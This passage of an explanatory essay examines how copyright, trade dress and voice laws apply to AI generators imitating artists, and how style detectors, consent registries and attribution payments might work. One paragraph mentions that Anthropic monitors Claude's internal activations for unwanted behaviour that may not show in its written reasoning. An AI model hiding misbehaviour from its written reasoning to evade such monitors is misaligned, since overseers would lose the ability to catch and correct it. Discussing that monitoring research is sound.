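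To win a training case in the EU, an artist has to prove that the developer copied the work, and that it did so despite a valid opt-out or without lawful access. The EU's AI Act helps a little with proving the copying. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of new general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training data. Under the European Commission's template, developers have to list the main data collections and the largest 10% of scraped internet domains. They don't have to list individual works, so an artist could read the whole summary without finding out whether a particular painting was included.

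Detection could fill some of this gap. A near-exact copy in a model's output is strong evidence that the developer trained on the work, but a style match is much weaker. *Copyright and wrong*, a conference presentation, describes a proposal that would avoid this problem by shifting the burden of proof. Under certain conditions, the law would presume that a model sold in the EU was trained on protected works unless the developer proved otherwise.

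British law looks stricter, since its mining exception covers only non-commercial research. A company that copies pictures in Britain to train a commercial model therefore needs permission. In December 2024 the government proposed an EU-style opt-out, which artists strongly opposed. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required the government to report on the issue by March 2026, and by then it had dropped the opt-out as its preferred option. The existing rule still gives artists little protection when a company copies their work abroad.

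### Fair use in the United States

US law has no opt-out for training. Developers rely on fair use as a defence. To decide whether it applies, courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was taken and the effect on the work's market.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California found that training generative models on books was fair use on the facts before them. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup excluded from that finding the pirated books that Anthropic had kept in a permanent library, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta mainly because the authors presented too little evidence of market harm.

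Chhabria also thought that plaintiffs could win many such cases with better evidence that a model floods the market with competing works, even if none of those works copies a particular book. The US Copyright Office took a similar view in a draft report on training in May 2025, but Alsup rejected the idea. If courts accept Chhabria's argument, style detectors would have a use in court that doesn't depend on anyone owning a style. An illustrator could use one to count the pictures in her style on a stock site before and after a model's release, then compare the change with her lost commissions.

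The argument is harder to make for one artist than for a whole market. Sales may have fallen for other reasons, and some of the matching pictures will be by people who have always worked in that style. It is also unclear how courts will treat images, and new cases are still being filed. In one, a car photography company accuses Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its photographs, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*.

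### Does a trained model contain copies?

If a model contains a copy of a work, the artist may have a claim against anyone who stores or distributes it, in addition to any claim over training. Courts in Munich and London reached different conclusions in November 2025 about whether a model contains such a copy.

In the Munich case, GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs and largely won. Thyagarajan reports that the court found that both the model's memorization of the lyrics and ChatGPT's reproduction of them infringed copyright. OpenAI has appealed. In July 2026 the same court ruled against Suno, a US music generator, over six compositions including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young". That judgment isn't final either.

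GEMA proved memorization from Suno's outputs and did not need evidence from inside the model. According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, each prompt contained a song's lyrics, its title and a style instruction, but nothing about melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. GEMA ran each prompt between 4 and 176 times. The court found that the matches with the original songs were too long and complex to be chance.

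Repeating a prompt makes a rare copy easier to find. If a prompt produced a recognisable copy 1% of the time, 176 attempts would have about an 83% chance of producing at least one. But repetition doesn't explain where a long melody comes from if it isn't in the prompt. The court's inference therefore seems sound, at least for the more distinctive passages. Suno had also admitted training on the songs.

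The court also held that a model's weights can store a work without containing it as a separate file, as long as someone can make the work perceptible by technical means. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared this to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original. The comparison is imperfect because a JPEG reliably opens as one picture, whereas a generator reproduces some of its training works, from some prompts, some of the time.

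Under this reasoning, the mining exception covers the copies a developer makes to prepare for training, but not the works that remain in the finished model. Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026), in *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, argue instead that training isn't reproduction as such. Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* accepts more of the ruling but calls for a minimum threshold, since some of GEMA's evidence consisted of fragments of about fifteen words.

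Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it couldn't show that any training happened in Britain. It then argued that the model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. The High Court disagreed because the weights didn't store Getty's pictures. In November 2026, Getty asked the Court of Appeal to overturn that ruling, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

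The two courts disagree less than it seems, because they heard different evidence. GEMA showed the Munich judges recognisable versions of specific songs. Getty relied on how Stability had made the model, and didn't argue that the weights contained its pictures. Researchers have extracted some training pictures from Stable Diffusion, so a claimant whose own picture was among them could bring a different case by showing the court the recovered picture, though that case might still fail.

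Signs of copying inside a model would mostly be supporting evidence here. For example, if a developer blamed the user's prompt for the resemblance, a large prediction gap could help rebut that claim. The absence of such signs would help a developer less, because even the best detectors miss many copies.

The Munich court ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in its models, with a penalty of €250,000 per breach, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*. Switching off the neurons that trigger a copy might not be enough to comply. When Kowalczuk and colleagues did this in an image generator, they still found other inputs that brought the copies back.

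In the US, the main case for visual artists is *Andersen v. Stability AI*, which Sarah Andersen and two other illustrators filed in January 2023. More artists, including Greg Rutkowski, joined later. In August 2024 Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims go ahead, including the claim that Stable Diffusion contains copies of the artists' works. The artists had quoted Stability's chief executive as saying that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate them. Kalu used almost the same ratio to argue that a model can't contain the pictures. Orrick didn't decide whether the model contains copies, and a schedule set in 2025 put the trial in April 2027.

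### Access and substantial similarity

In the US, someone who sues over a particular output must prove that they own a valid copyright and that the defendant copied protected parts of the work. Because there is rarely a witness to the copying, courts accept indirect evidence that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar in ways that suggest copying. The claimant must also show that the output is substantially similar to the protected parts of the work.

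For a generator, access usually means that the work was in the training data. Training records are the best evidence of this, and artists could search the public LAION collection. An attribution score could help when there are no records, but it would be weak evidence for a model trained on a lot of data, since Dai and Gifford found that attribution to individual artists weakens as the training set grows.

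Even perfect proof of access wouldn't make up for a lack of similarity. Some courts used to require less similarity when the evidence of access was strong, but the federal appeals court that covers California abandoned that rule in 2020, in a case about Led Zeppelin's "Stairway to Heaven". An artist who proved that a developer had trained on all her paintings would still lose a claim over an output that imitated only her style.

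Copy-detection scores such as SSCD are more relevant to similarity, although a score above 0.5 has no legal meaning. Two photographs of the same mountain could score high because they share a subject, but copyright in one wouldn't stop someone from taking the other. CSD has a worse problem because it measures style, which copyright mostly doesn't protect. For music, the right tool depends on who is suing. GEMA's case concerned compositions, so a fingerprint that identifies recordings would have missed newly generated versions. A program like CLEWS, which recognises different versions of a song, would suit that claim better.

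European courts ask whether protected elements of the original are recognisable in the later work. Rosati (2026) calls this standard "puzzling" in *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche*. The European Copyright Society says the EU still needs an infringement test for AI outputs. In the Suno case, the judges themselves compared the music.

Companies' willingness to use detectors also depends on who is responsible for an infringing output. The Munich court held Suno responsible, rather than its users, because Suno had chosen the training data and its model had determined the music. Szpunar, discussing chatbots that retrieve news articles from the web, suggests that the provider should be liable if reusing articles is part of its business model, or if it hasn't taken credible and effective measures to prevent that reuse. If courts applied the same approach to images, a company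 with a good copy detector would have a better defence than one that had never checked for copies.

### Why an artist can't own a style

Copyright protects the particular form in which an artist expresses an idea. The US statute excludes ideas, methods and concepts, and courts generally put style in the same category. In *Dave Grossman Designs v. Bortin* (1972), a federal court in Illinois gave the example of Picasso, who could have a copyright in his Cubist portrait of three women but couldn't stop others from painting three women in a Cubist manner unless they copied his picture.

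Style can still count towards infringement when an imitator also copies other elements of a work. Saul Steinberg, whose signature ChatGPT has put on new cartoons, won such a case in 1987. He had drawn a famous *New Yorker* cover that showed the world beyond Manhattan shrinking into the distance, and Columbia Pictures used a similar view on a film poster. The court called style one ingredient of expression, but it also relied on specific buildings and other details that the poster shared with the cover. A style fingerprint would have been relevant evidence in that case, but far from enough to win it.

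In its July 2024 report on digital replicas, the US Copyright Office decided not to recommend that a new federal law protect artistic style. The Office took artists' concerns seriously but worried that letting them own a style would restrict people who learn from and build on earlier work. It also thought existing law could address some of the harm, such as outputs that copy protected expression or mislead buyers about who made them. It left open the possibility of revisiting the question if those laws prove inadequate.

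Artists reply that imitation can do more harm now that generators exist. A human imitator needs years of practice and can make only so many pictures. A model can make thousands in a day, people can find it by searching for the artist's name, and it may have been trained on the artist's own work without payment. This is a strong argument, but it doesn't settle where one artist's style ends. Frochte found that CSD places some artists' work closer to a rival's than to the rest of their own, so a court that relied on it could easily give one painter control over another's natural way of working.

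The *Andersen* artists have also made a claim under trade dress, which protects a distinctive look that buyers associate with one source. They argue that Midjourney imitates recurring elements and techniques in their work, and that it promoted a list of more than 4,700 artists' names as styles its generator could produce. Orrick let this claim continue, along with one for false endorsement. The artists will have to show that the public associates the look with them and is likely to be confused. A fingerprint could help show that the look is consistent and distinctive, but surveys of buyers would be better evidence of what the public thinks.

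European law has moved further towards protecting the imitator. In April 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a two-second Kraftwerk sample that the producer Moses Pelham had looped in a hip-hop song. *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026) explains that the exception can cover an "overt stylistic imitation", even when it uses protected elements of the original. The new work has to evoke an existing one, differ from it noticeably and engage with it in a recognisable artistic dialogue. The test is whether someone who knows the original would recognise the pastiche, so nobody has to prove what the imitator intended.

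TechnoLlama's *Pastiche or cliche* argues that the ruling could protect many AI pictures, such as a llama in the style of Gustav Klimt. It adds that the pastiche exception doesn't cover memorized copies or concealed imitation, and that a generic fantasy landscape probably isn't in dialogue with any particular work. Courts may also refuse to protect outputs that take the original's market. In countries with this exception, a strong style match could help the defendant by showing that the picture openly refers to the artist. But a detector score can't show whether the picture also engages with the original or merely replaces it.

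### Voices, names and signatures

An imitated singer usually has better legal options than an imitated painter. When Bette Midler refused to sing in a Ford car advertisement, the company's agency hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her. A federal appeals court ruled in 1988 that deliberately imitating a widely known singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful under California law. Copyright would not have helped Midler, because US copyright in a recording doesn't stop anyone from making a new recording that sounds like it.

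More recent laws and proposals deal with generated voices directly.

| Law or proposal | Status | What it covers | Protection after death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Unauthorised use of a person's name, photograph, voice or likeness, including a simulated voice | 10 years, or longer if commercial use continues |
| NO FAKES bill (US Congress) | Reintroduced in April 2025 | Highly realistic digital replicas of a person's voice or appearance | Up to 70 years |
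| Denmark's copyright amendment | Proposed in 2025, with a planned start in March 2026 | Realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance or voice, or of an artist's performance | 50 years |

If Congress doesn't pass the NO FAKES bill before its current term ends in January 2027, supporters will have to introduce it again.

All three depend on whether a voice or likeness is recognisable as a particular person, so speaker verification is directly relevant. But software might match two recordings of a voice that no member of the public would recognise. An impressionist could also fool listeners even if the software found no match. A claimant would do well to present evidence from both software and listeners.

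Training matters much less here than in copyright law, because a model can clone a voice it never trained on. So an attribution score near zero would be little defence for someone who released a convincing fake.

Looking inside the model could be more useful against its suppliers. The ELVIS Act also applies to anyone who distributes a tool whose primary purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission. If a model speaks in one singer's voice by default, without any reference recording, that is good evidence of its purpose. A probe could help show that the voice is built into the weights, but playing the court a few unprompted outputs would often be simpler. The Act wouldn't apply to a tool like Kalu's merely for imitating a style of illustration.

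The NO FAKES bill would require some platforms that receive a valid complaint about a fake to remove further copies using digital fingerprints. These fingerprints identify particular files or recordings, so the requirement wouldn't cover a new song in the same cloned voice.

For names and signatures, the main issue is usually whether people were misled. In US false endorsement law, the test is whether the public is likely to think that an artist was involved with a product. People wrote to Brendan Loper to ask if the Dolly Parton cartoon was his, which is better evidence of this than any reading of ChatGPT's activations would be, although he would still have to show that his name was used commercially. British law also lets artists object to having someone else's work falsely attributed to them, and a false signature seems to fit that rule well. Getty had some success with a similar problem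 when the High Court found that early versions of Stable Diffusion had infringed its trade marks in a few cases by reproducing its watermark.

### Getting a detector into evidence

A claimant needs access to a model to examine its activations. In US litigation, the parties can demand relevant documents and data from each other before trial, which could include weights and training records. German procedure has no equivalent, as SKW Schwarz explains in its account of the Suno case, so a claimant there may have to rely on the model's outputs, as GEMA did.

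US federal judges also decide whether expert evidence is reliable enough to use. Since the Supreme Court's *Daubert* decision in 1993, they have considered whether others have tested a method, whether it has a known error rate and whether specialists accept it. The error rate would be a problem for IntroStyle and the ACE-Step probe, because their developers don't report false positive rates. A judge might still admit evidence from a detector with a modest error rate and let the other side challenge it.

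The error rate also has to fit the dispute. The evidential value of a match is

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{match}\mid\text{imitation})}{P(\text{match}\mid\text{no imitation})}$$

Suppose a Monet detector flags 86% of imitations and 1% of unrelated pictures, as StyleSentinel did in its tests. A match would multiply the odds of imitation by 86. But a defendant would probably say that the picture follows Sisley or Impressionism in general. If the detector also flagged 30% of pictures in Sisley's style, the same match would multiply the odds by less than three. An expert who had tested the detector only on unrelated art could not give the court this second figure, which the case would depend on.

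## How would a consent system built on detection work?

Few artists can afford to sue, so a consent system would have to settle most cases out of court. No one appears to run a complete system for artists' styles, but registries, art platforms and music companies have built parts of one. In a complete system, artists would enrol and state what they allow. The company running a generator would check the generator's outputs against their work and act on any match, and people could appeal.

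### Enrolling an artist

Open Future (2024) lists four things a training opt-out has to specify: how to identify the works, what terms artists use to refuse, how the refusal reaches developers, and what effect it has. A registry for styles needs all four, as well as proof that the person enrolling is the artist.

The company Spawning runs a registry for opting out of AI training. Artists use its site, Have I Been Trained?, to search the LAION-5B image collection and add their pictures to a Do Not Train list. The registry lists pictures one by one, so it can cover work hosted on other people's sites. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* points out that a website's own opt-out can't do this. But finding all the pictures takes time. According to a profile titled *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, the registry covers only future training data.

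The larger burden is that an artist might have to refuse in many places. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news media standards body IPTC, counts at least ten technical ways to opt out, which don't always agree. Developers may not follow them consistently. The Internet Architecture Board (IAB) found considerable differences in how AI crawlers treat robots.txt files. Refusals can also get lost when one organisation passes data to another. Common Crawl (2025), which maintains a public archive of web pages, published every legal opt-out request it had received because many users of its data didn't know about them. A single registry that every developer had to check would save artists much of this work.

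False claims matter more in a style registry than in a training registry. A false claim in a training registry may lead developers to leave a picture out of future models, but an impostor in a style registry could block other people's pictures or collect their fees. To verify claims, the registry could ask artists to post a code on a website that has shown their work for years, or ask a publisher or gallery to vouch for them. Singers could record a random sentence in person, since a cloned voice might pass a remote check.

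The registry should record separate answers about training, imitation and use of the artist's name. A client who owns a picture would answer the question about training for that picture.

Next, the artist would supply reference works that cover everything they want protected. The registry would set some aside to check that the detector recognises works that weren't used to build it. It would have to keep the original files, because a new detector can't use embeddings from an old one. It would also have to keep those files secure, because clean images by a single artist are ideal for fine-tuning a model to imitate that artist.

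Finally, the registry should test whether the detector can tell the new artist from similar ones. If it can't, as CSD couldn't for some of the artists in Frochte's collection, the registry could still protect the artist's name, signature and individual pictures, but it shouldn't enforce a claim to the style.

### Opt-out, opt-in and the music deals

ArtStation, a portfolio site popular with professional game artists, recently changed its default for AI training. Its "NoAI" tag was originally opt-in because, according to ArtStation's *NoAI Tagging on Projects*, the site didn't want its terms to "stifle AI research". In September 2026, under its new owner KitBash, ArtStation applied the tag to all new and existing work, though artists can switch it off to allow training. 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work* reports that ArtStation is also blocking known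 AI crawlers but admits it can't stop all scraping. Plunkett (2026), in *ArtStation Has New Owners*, describes artists' reactions as mostly between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late".

Detecting imitation suits an opt-out rule much better than an opt-in rule, because artists who opt out can supply reference works to compare with outputs. An opt-in system has to protect every artist who hasn't agreed, including those who have never heard of the registry, and it may have none of their work for comparison.

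A company can partly enforce consent by refusing requests that name artists. OpenAI's system card for the image generator it added to ChatGPT in March 2025 describes refusing requests for the style of a living artist. But a rule like this can miss a request that names only a magazine, as with the fake *New Yorker* cartoons.

Music companies have instead put opt-in terms into contracts. Universal Music Group settled its lawsuit against the song generator Udio with a plan for a new subscription service. Universal's artists can opt in, and Electronic Groove's *UMG and Udio resolve lawsuit, announce AI music platform for 2026* reports that those who do will be paid for both training and outputs. Users won't be able to download songs, according to Newsday. This makes enforcement easier, because Udio can withdraw a song without having to find copies across the internet.

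In September 2026 that service was still in development. The same month, Universal and the audio company ElevenLabs agreed to launch a remix platform that will use only music by artists who opt in (ArtistDirect, *Universal Music Group Teams With ElevenLabs to Launch Fan-Focused AI Remix Platform*, 2026). ElevenLabs (2026) says the platform will include "personalized vocal experiences", so artists may need to make separate decisions about the use of their voices and their recordings.

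Consent is more complicated when several people made a song. Music Business Worldwide's *UMG’s Udio deal prompts questions from Irving Azoff* reports that the Music Artists Coalition, an advocacy group, asked what happens when songwriters or performers on the same track disagree. If one refusal excludes the track, a performer can cost the songwriter a fee, but if the majority decides, the track can be included despite that performer's refusal.

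Suno released its licensed v6 models on September 9, 2026. It trained them from scratch on music from Warner Music Group, BMG and Believe, and on data about which song versions users preferred, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). It also retired its older models, which it could do because they ran on its own service.

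These partners control which tracks Suno uses, but a label's consent isn't the same as an artist's. ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026) reports that the labels decide how to share the revenue with artists, and that the companies haven't disclosed which artists consented. Constantin's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* (2026) adds that Believe's artists can choose whether to take part in the new Suno products, but that Suno has revealed little about its training data. Eight days before the launch, singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists filed a proposed class action accusing Suno of exploiting their names and likenesses without consent. A label's licence for recordings wouldn't necessarily give Suno permission to use an artist's name or likeness.

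### Matching the detector to the claim

Once artists have stated what they refuse, the system needs evidence that fits each refusal. The table shows what a match from each method can support and who can run it.

| Method | What a match can support | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Text recognition | The picture contains a name or signature | Anyone with the picture |
| Copy detection | The output reproduces a particular work | Anyone with the output and the original |
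| Style fingerprint | The output resembles an artist's work | Anyone with the output and reference works |
| Speaker verification | The voice sounds like a particular person | Anyone with the output and a recording of that person |
| Signs of copying inside the model | The model is probably reproducing a training work | The developer, or anyone if the weights are open |
| Probe during generation | The activations resemble those the probe learned to link with an artist | The developer, or anyone if the weights are open |
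| Training data attribution | Particular works influenced the output, mainly in small or fine-tuned models | Someone with the model and its training data |
| Training records | The developer trained on the work | The developer, or anyone who obtains the records |

An artist who has refused to let their work be used for training should start with the training records or a near-exact copy of their work. If the artist's objection is to imitation, a style fingerprint is usually the best place to start. A company that relied on activations inside a closed model would have to let an independent auditor test the detector.

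Anthropic already monitors the activations of its Claude language models in production. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the company wants to catch unwanted behaviour that may not show up in a model's written reasoning. It runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. This is only indirect evidence, because Claude's behaviour is a different problem from artists' styles. Still, it would be odd for an image service to depend mainly on a less tested version of the same approach.

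### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a service generates 10 million images a day, and one in 1,000 imitates an enrolled artist. Its detector catches 90% of the imitations and has a false positive rate of 1%. The best style detectors have achieved similar figures, though only against unrelated art. Each day the service would get

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 \times 0.90 = 9{,}000 \text{ true alarms}$$

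$$10{,}000{,}000 \times 0.999 \times 0.01 = 99{,}900 \text{ false alarms}$$

Only about 8% of the alarms would be correct, and the detector would still miss 1,000 imitations. If checking an alarm took one minute, the service would need about 227 reviewers working eight-hour days. For half the alarms to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09% without the detector missing any more imitations.

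This calculation uses a 1% false positive rate for the whole registry. If each artist has a separate detector with that rate, the problem grows with every enrolment. With $n$ detectors that each have a false positive rate $p$ and make independent mistakes, the chance that an ordinary image sets off at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The table applies this to the 9.99 million images a day that don't imitate anyone enrolled, with $p$ at 1%.

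| Enrolled artists | Ordinary images flagged at least once | Number per day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99,900 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 955,000 |
| 100 | 63.4% | 6.33 million |
| 1,000 | more than 99.9% | 9.99 million |

Real detectors wouldn't make independent mistakes. The detectors for Monet and Sisley, for example, would often wrongly flag the same pictures, so the system would flag fewer pictures but attach more names to each. The expected number of false matches per ordinary picture would still be $np$.

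To keep the overall rate near 1% with 1,000 artists, each detector could wrongly flag only about one picture in 100,000. This accuracy would be difficult to verify, because the service would have to test each detector on about 300,000 ordinary pictures without a single mistake to be about 95% confident that its rate was low enough. The test pictures would also have to include plenty of work by similar artists. A single classifier that picks the closest artist would avoid running 1,000 detectors, but each new artist would still increase the chance that an ordinary picture falls close to someone's work.

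The service could reduce false alarms by checking only pictures it already has reason to suspect, such as those whose prompts name an enrolled artist. Suppose 10,000 prompts a day contain such a name, and half produce the artist's style. The same detector would flag 4,500 imitations and only 50 other pictures. There would probably be more false alarms than this, because a failed imitation of Monet may still look more like Monet than a random picture does. The service could also check uploaded reference pictures and fine-tuned models, but it would still miss users who describe a style without naming anyone.

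### Choosing what to do about a match

Blocking makes sense when the evidence is strong, such as a false signature, or a named artist together with a close style match. In the first example, blocking on a style match alone would stop about 11 ordinary pictures for every imitation. Someone making a poster might lose an hour's work because the detector confused two Impressionists.

A label inconveniences the user less, but it could harm the artist. If the service marked a picture "resembles the work of Hollie Mengert", it would attach her name to another picture she didn't make, which was her main complaint. A private warning to the user avoids this, though some users will ignore it.

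The service could also notify the artist. With 1,000 enrolled artists and the original 108,900 alarms, each artist would receive an average of 109 notices a day, about nine of them correct. Including the prompts and pictures in these notices would expose users' private work. A weekly count and a few public examples would probably be more useful to artists, and might show, for instance, that a new fine-tuned model had caused a sudden rise in the count.

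ArtStation already gives viewers some control over a threshold, although its filter is for AI-made pictures, not imitations of particular artists. Creative Bloq's *Is ArtStation's new AI art policy good enough?* describes the system, which was introduced in November 2026. Artists declare whether a work is AI-generated, mixed or made without generative AI, and users can report work they think is mislabelled. The "Strict" setting hides a picture after just a few reports, while "Loose" hides only pictures with the strongest signals. A mistake under "Strict" therefore hides a picture from some viewers without removing it from the site. But a few wrong or malicious reports could still make a human artist harder to find.

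### Paying artists by attribution

If the service in the example paid the matched artist one cent for every alarm instead of blocking the picture, the user would keep the picture, but about 92% of the money would be paid for false matches. Artists with common styles would probably receive the most, since their detectors would flag the most unrelated pictures. This would give people a reason to enrol work that was as generic as possible.

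The Swedish music rights society STIM is trying a different approach, which ties payment to influence instead of resemblance. In September 2025 it licensed the start-up Songfox, which must use software from the company Sureel to trace generated songs back to human-made works (Desmarais, 2025). CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* describes third-party attribution as mandatory. The licence began as a pilot covering only a limited number of works, according to RouteNote.

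STIM divides the money in two ways. It shares payment for training equally among all the works in the licence, and links payment for generated music to the works that influenced each output. Its public explanation doesn't give a formula, but a simple version would pay work $i$

$$P_i = R\,\frac{a_i}{\sum_j a_j}$$

where $R$ is the money an output earns and $a_i$ is the work's attribution score. If an output earns 10 kronor and two songs score 0.6 and 0.2, they receive 7.50 and 2.50 kronor. Scores of 0.006 and 0.002 would produce the same payments, even though the method had found almost no influence. A fair system therefore needs a minimum score, below which it divides the money some other way.

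Where attribution isn't reliable, STIM falls back on basing payment on how the AI service used the works in its training data. It calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and initially requires licensees to submit monthly analyses so that it can evaluate the technology. This caution seems right, because attribution to single works weakened in Dai and Gifford's image experiments as the training data grew. Songs from a small licensed catalogue may be easier to trace than pictures from the whole web, but if attribution weakens in music too, STIM will have to use its fallback more often as the catalogue grows.

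STIM's licence was also meant to use a neutral attribution provider. AInauten's *How Musicians Can Get Paid for Training AI* reports that Warner Music Group has since acquired Sureel. If Warner's songs share a payment pool with other people's, Warner will earn more when Sureel, which measures influence, gives its songs higher scores. That doesn't mean the scores are biased, but somebody independent should test them, for example with songs generated by small models whose training data the tester knows.

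### Keeping evidence and hearing appeals

An appeal is only useful if the service can show what happened. For each match, it should save the output, the prompt, any uploaded reference, the model version and the random seed that set the starting noise. It should also keep the detector's version, score and threshold, since an update might change the result.

Saving all the activations would be impractical. SAeUron reads 1,280 activations for each of 256 cells at 50 steps. At two bytes per number, that is about 33 megabytes per picture, or 328 terabytes a day for 10 million pictures. IntroStyle's summary of 2,560 numbers would need only about 51 gigabytes a day. The service could instead regenerate a disputed picture from its saved prompt and seed and read the activations then, but only if it still had the same model. A company that retires a model, as Suno did, might therefore need to keep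 a locked copy for disputes, even if artists or a court want it to delete the model.

Appeals might come from a user whose picture the service blocked, an enrolled artist who thinks the service missed an imitation, or another artist who works in a similar style. If one in 20 users appealed when a false alarm blocked their picture, the service in the example would receive about 5,000 of these appeals a day, which is another reason to block only on strong evidence.

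Reviewers should see the disputed picture alongside works by several similar artists, without knowing which artist the detector picked. They would need to know the field, since untrained people did badly at this kind of matching in Somepalli and colleagues' test. If another artist can show dated work in the same style from before the enrolled artist began using it, the registry should narrow or remove the claim. It should ban anyone who repeatedly makes false claims and require them to repay any fees.

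The system shouldn't apply style detectors to human work, because a platform that scanned every upload could punish painters for learning from each other. A company checking its own generator's outputs at least knows that a machine produced them. But an illustrator who uploads her own sketch for the generator to colour might still trigger the detector for another artist's style, so she would need a quick way to show that the style was already hers.

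Some artists might still avoid a style after seeing a rival's name in the registry, even if nobody scanned their work. The registry could reduce this risk by stating that enrolment gives no one ownership of a style, and by publishing the outcomes of appeals so artists could see which claims had failed. This wouldn't reassure everyone, particularly younger artists whose styles are still close to those of the people they learned from.
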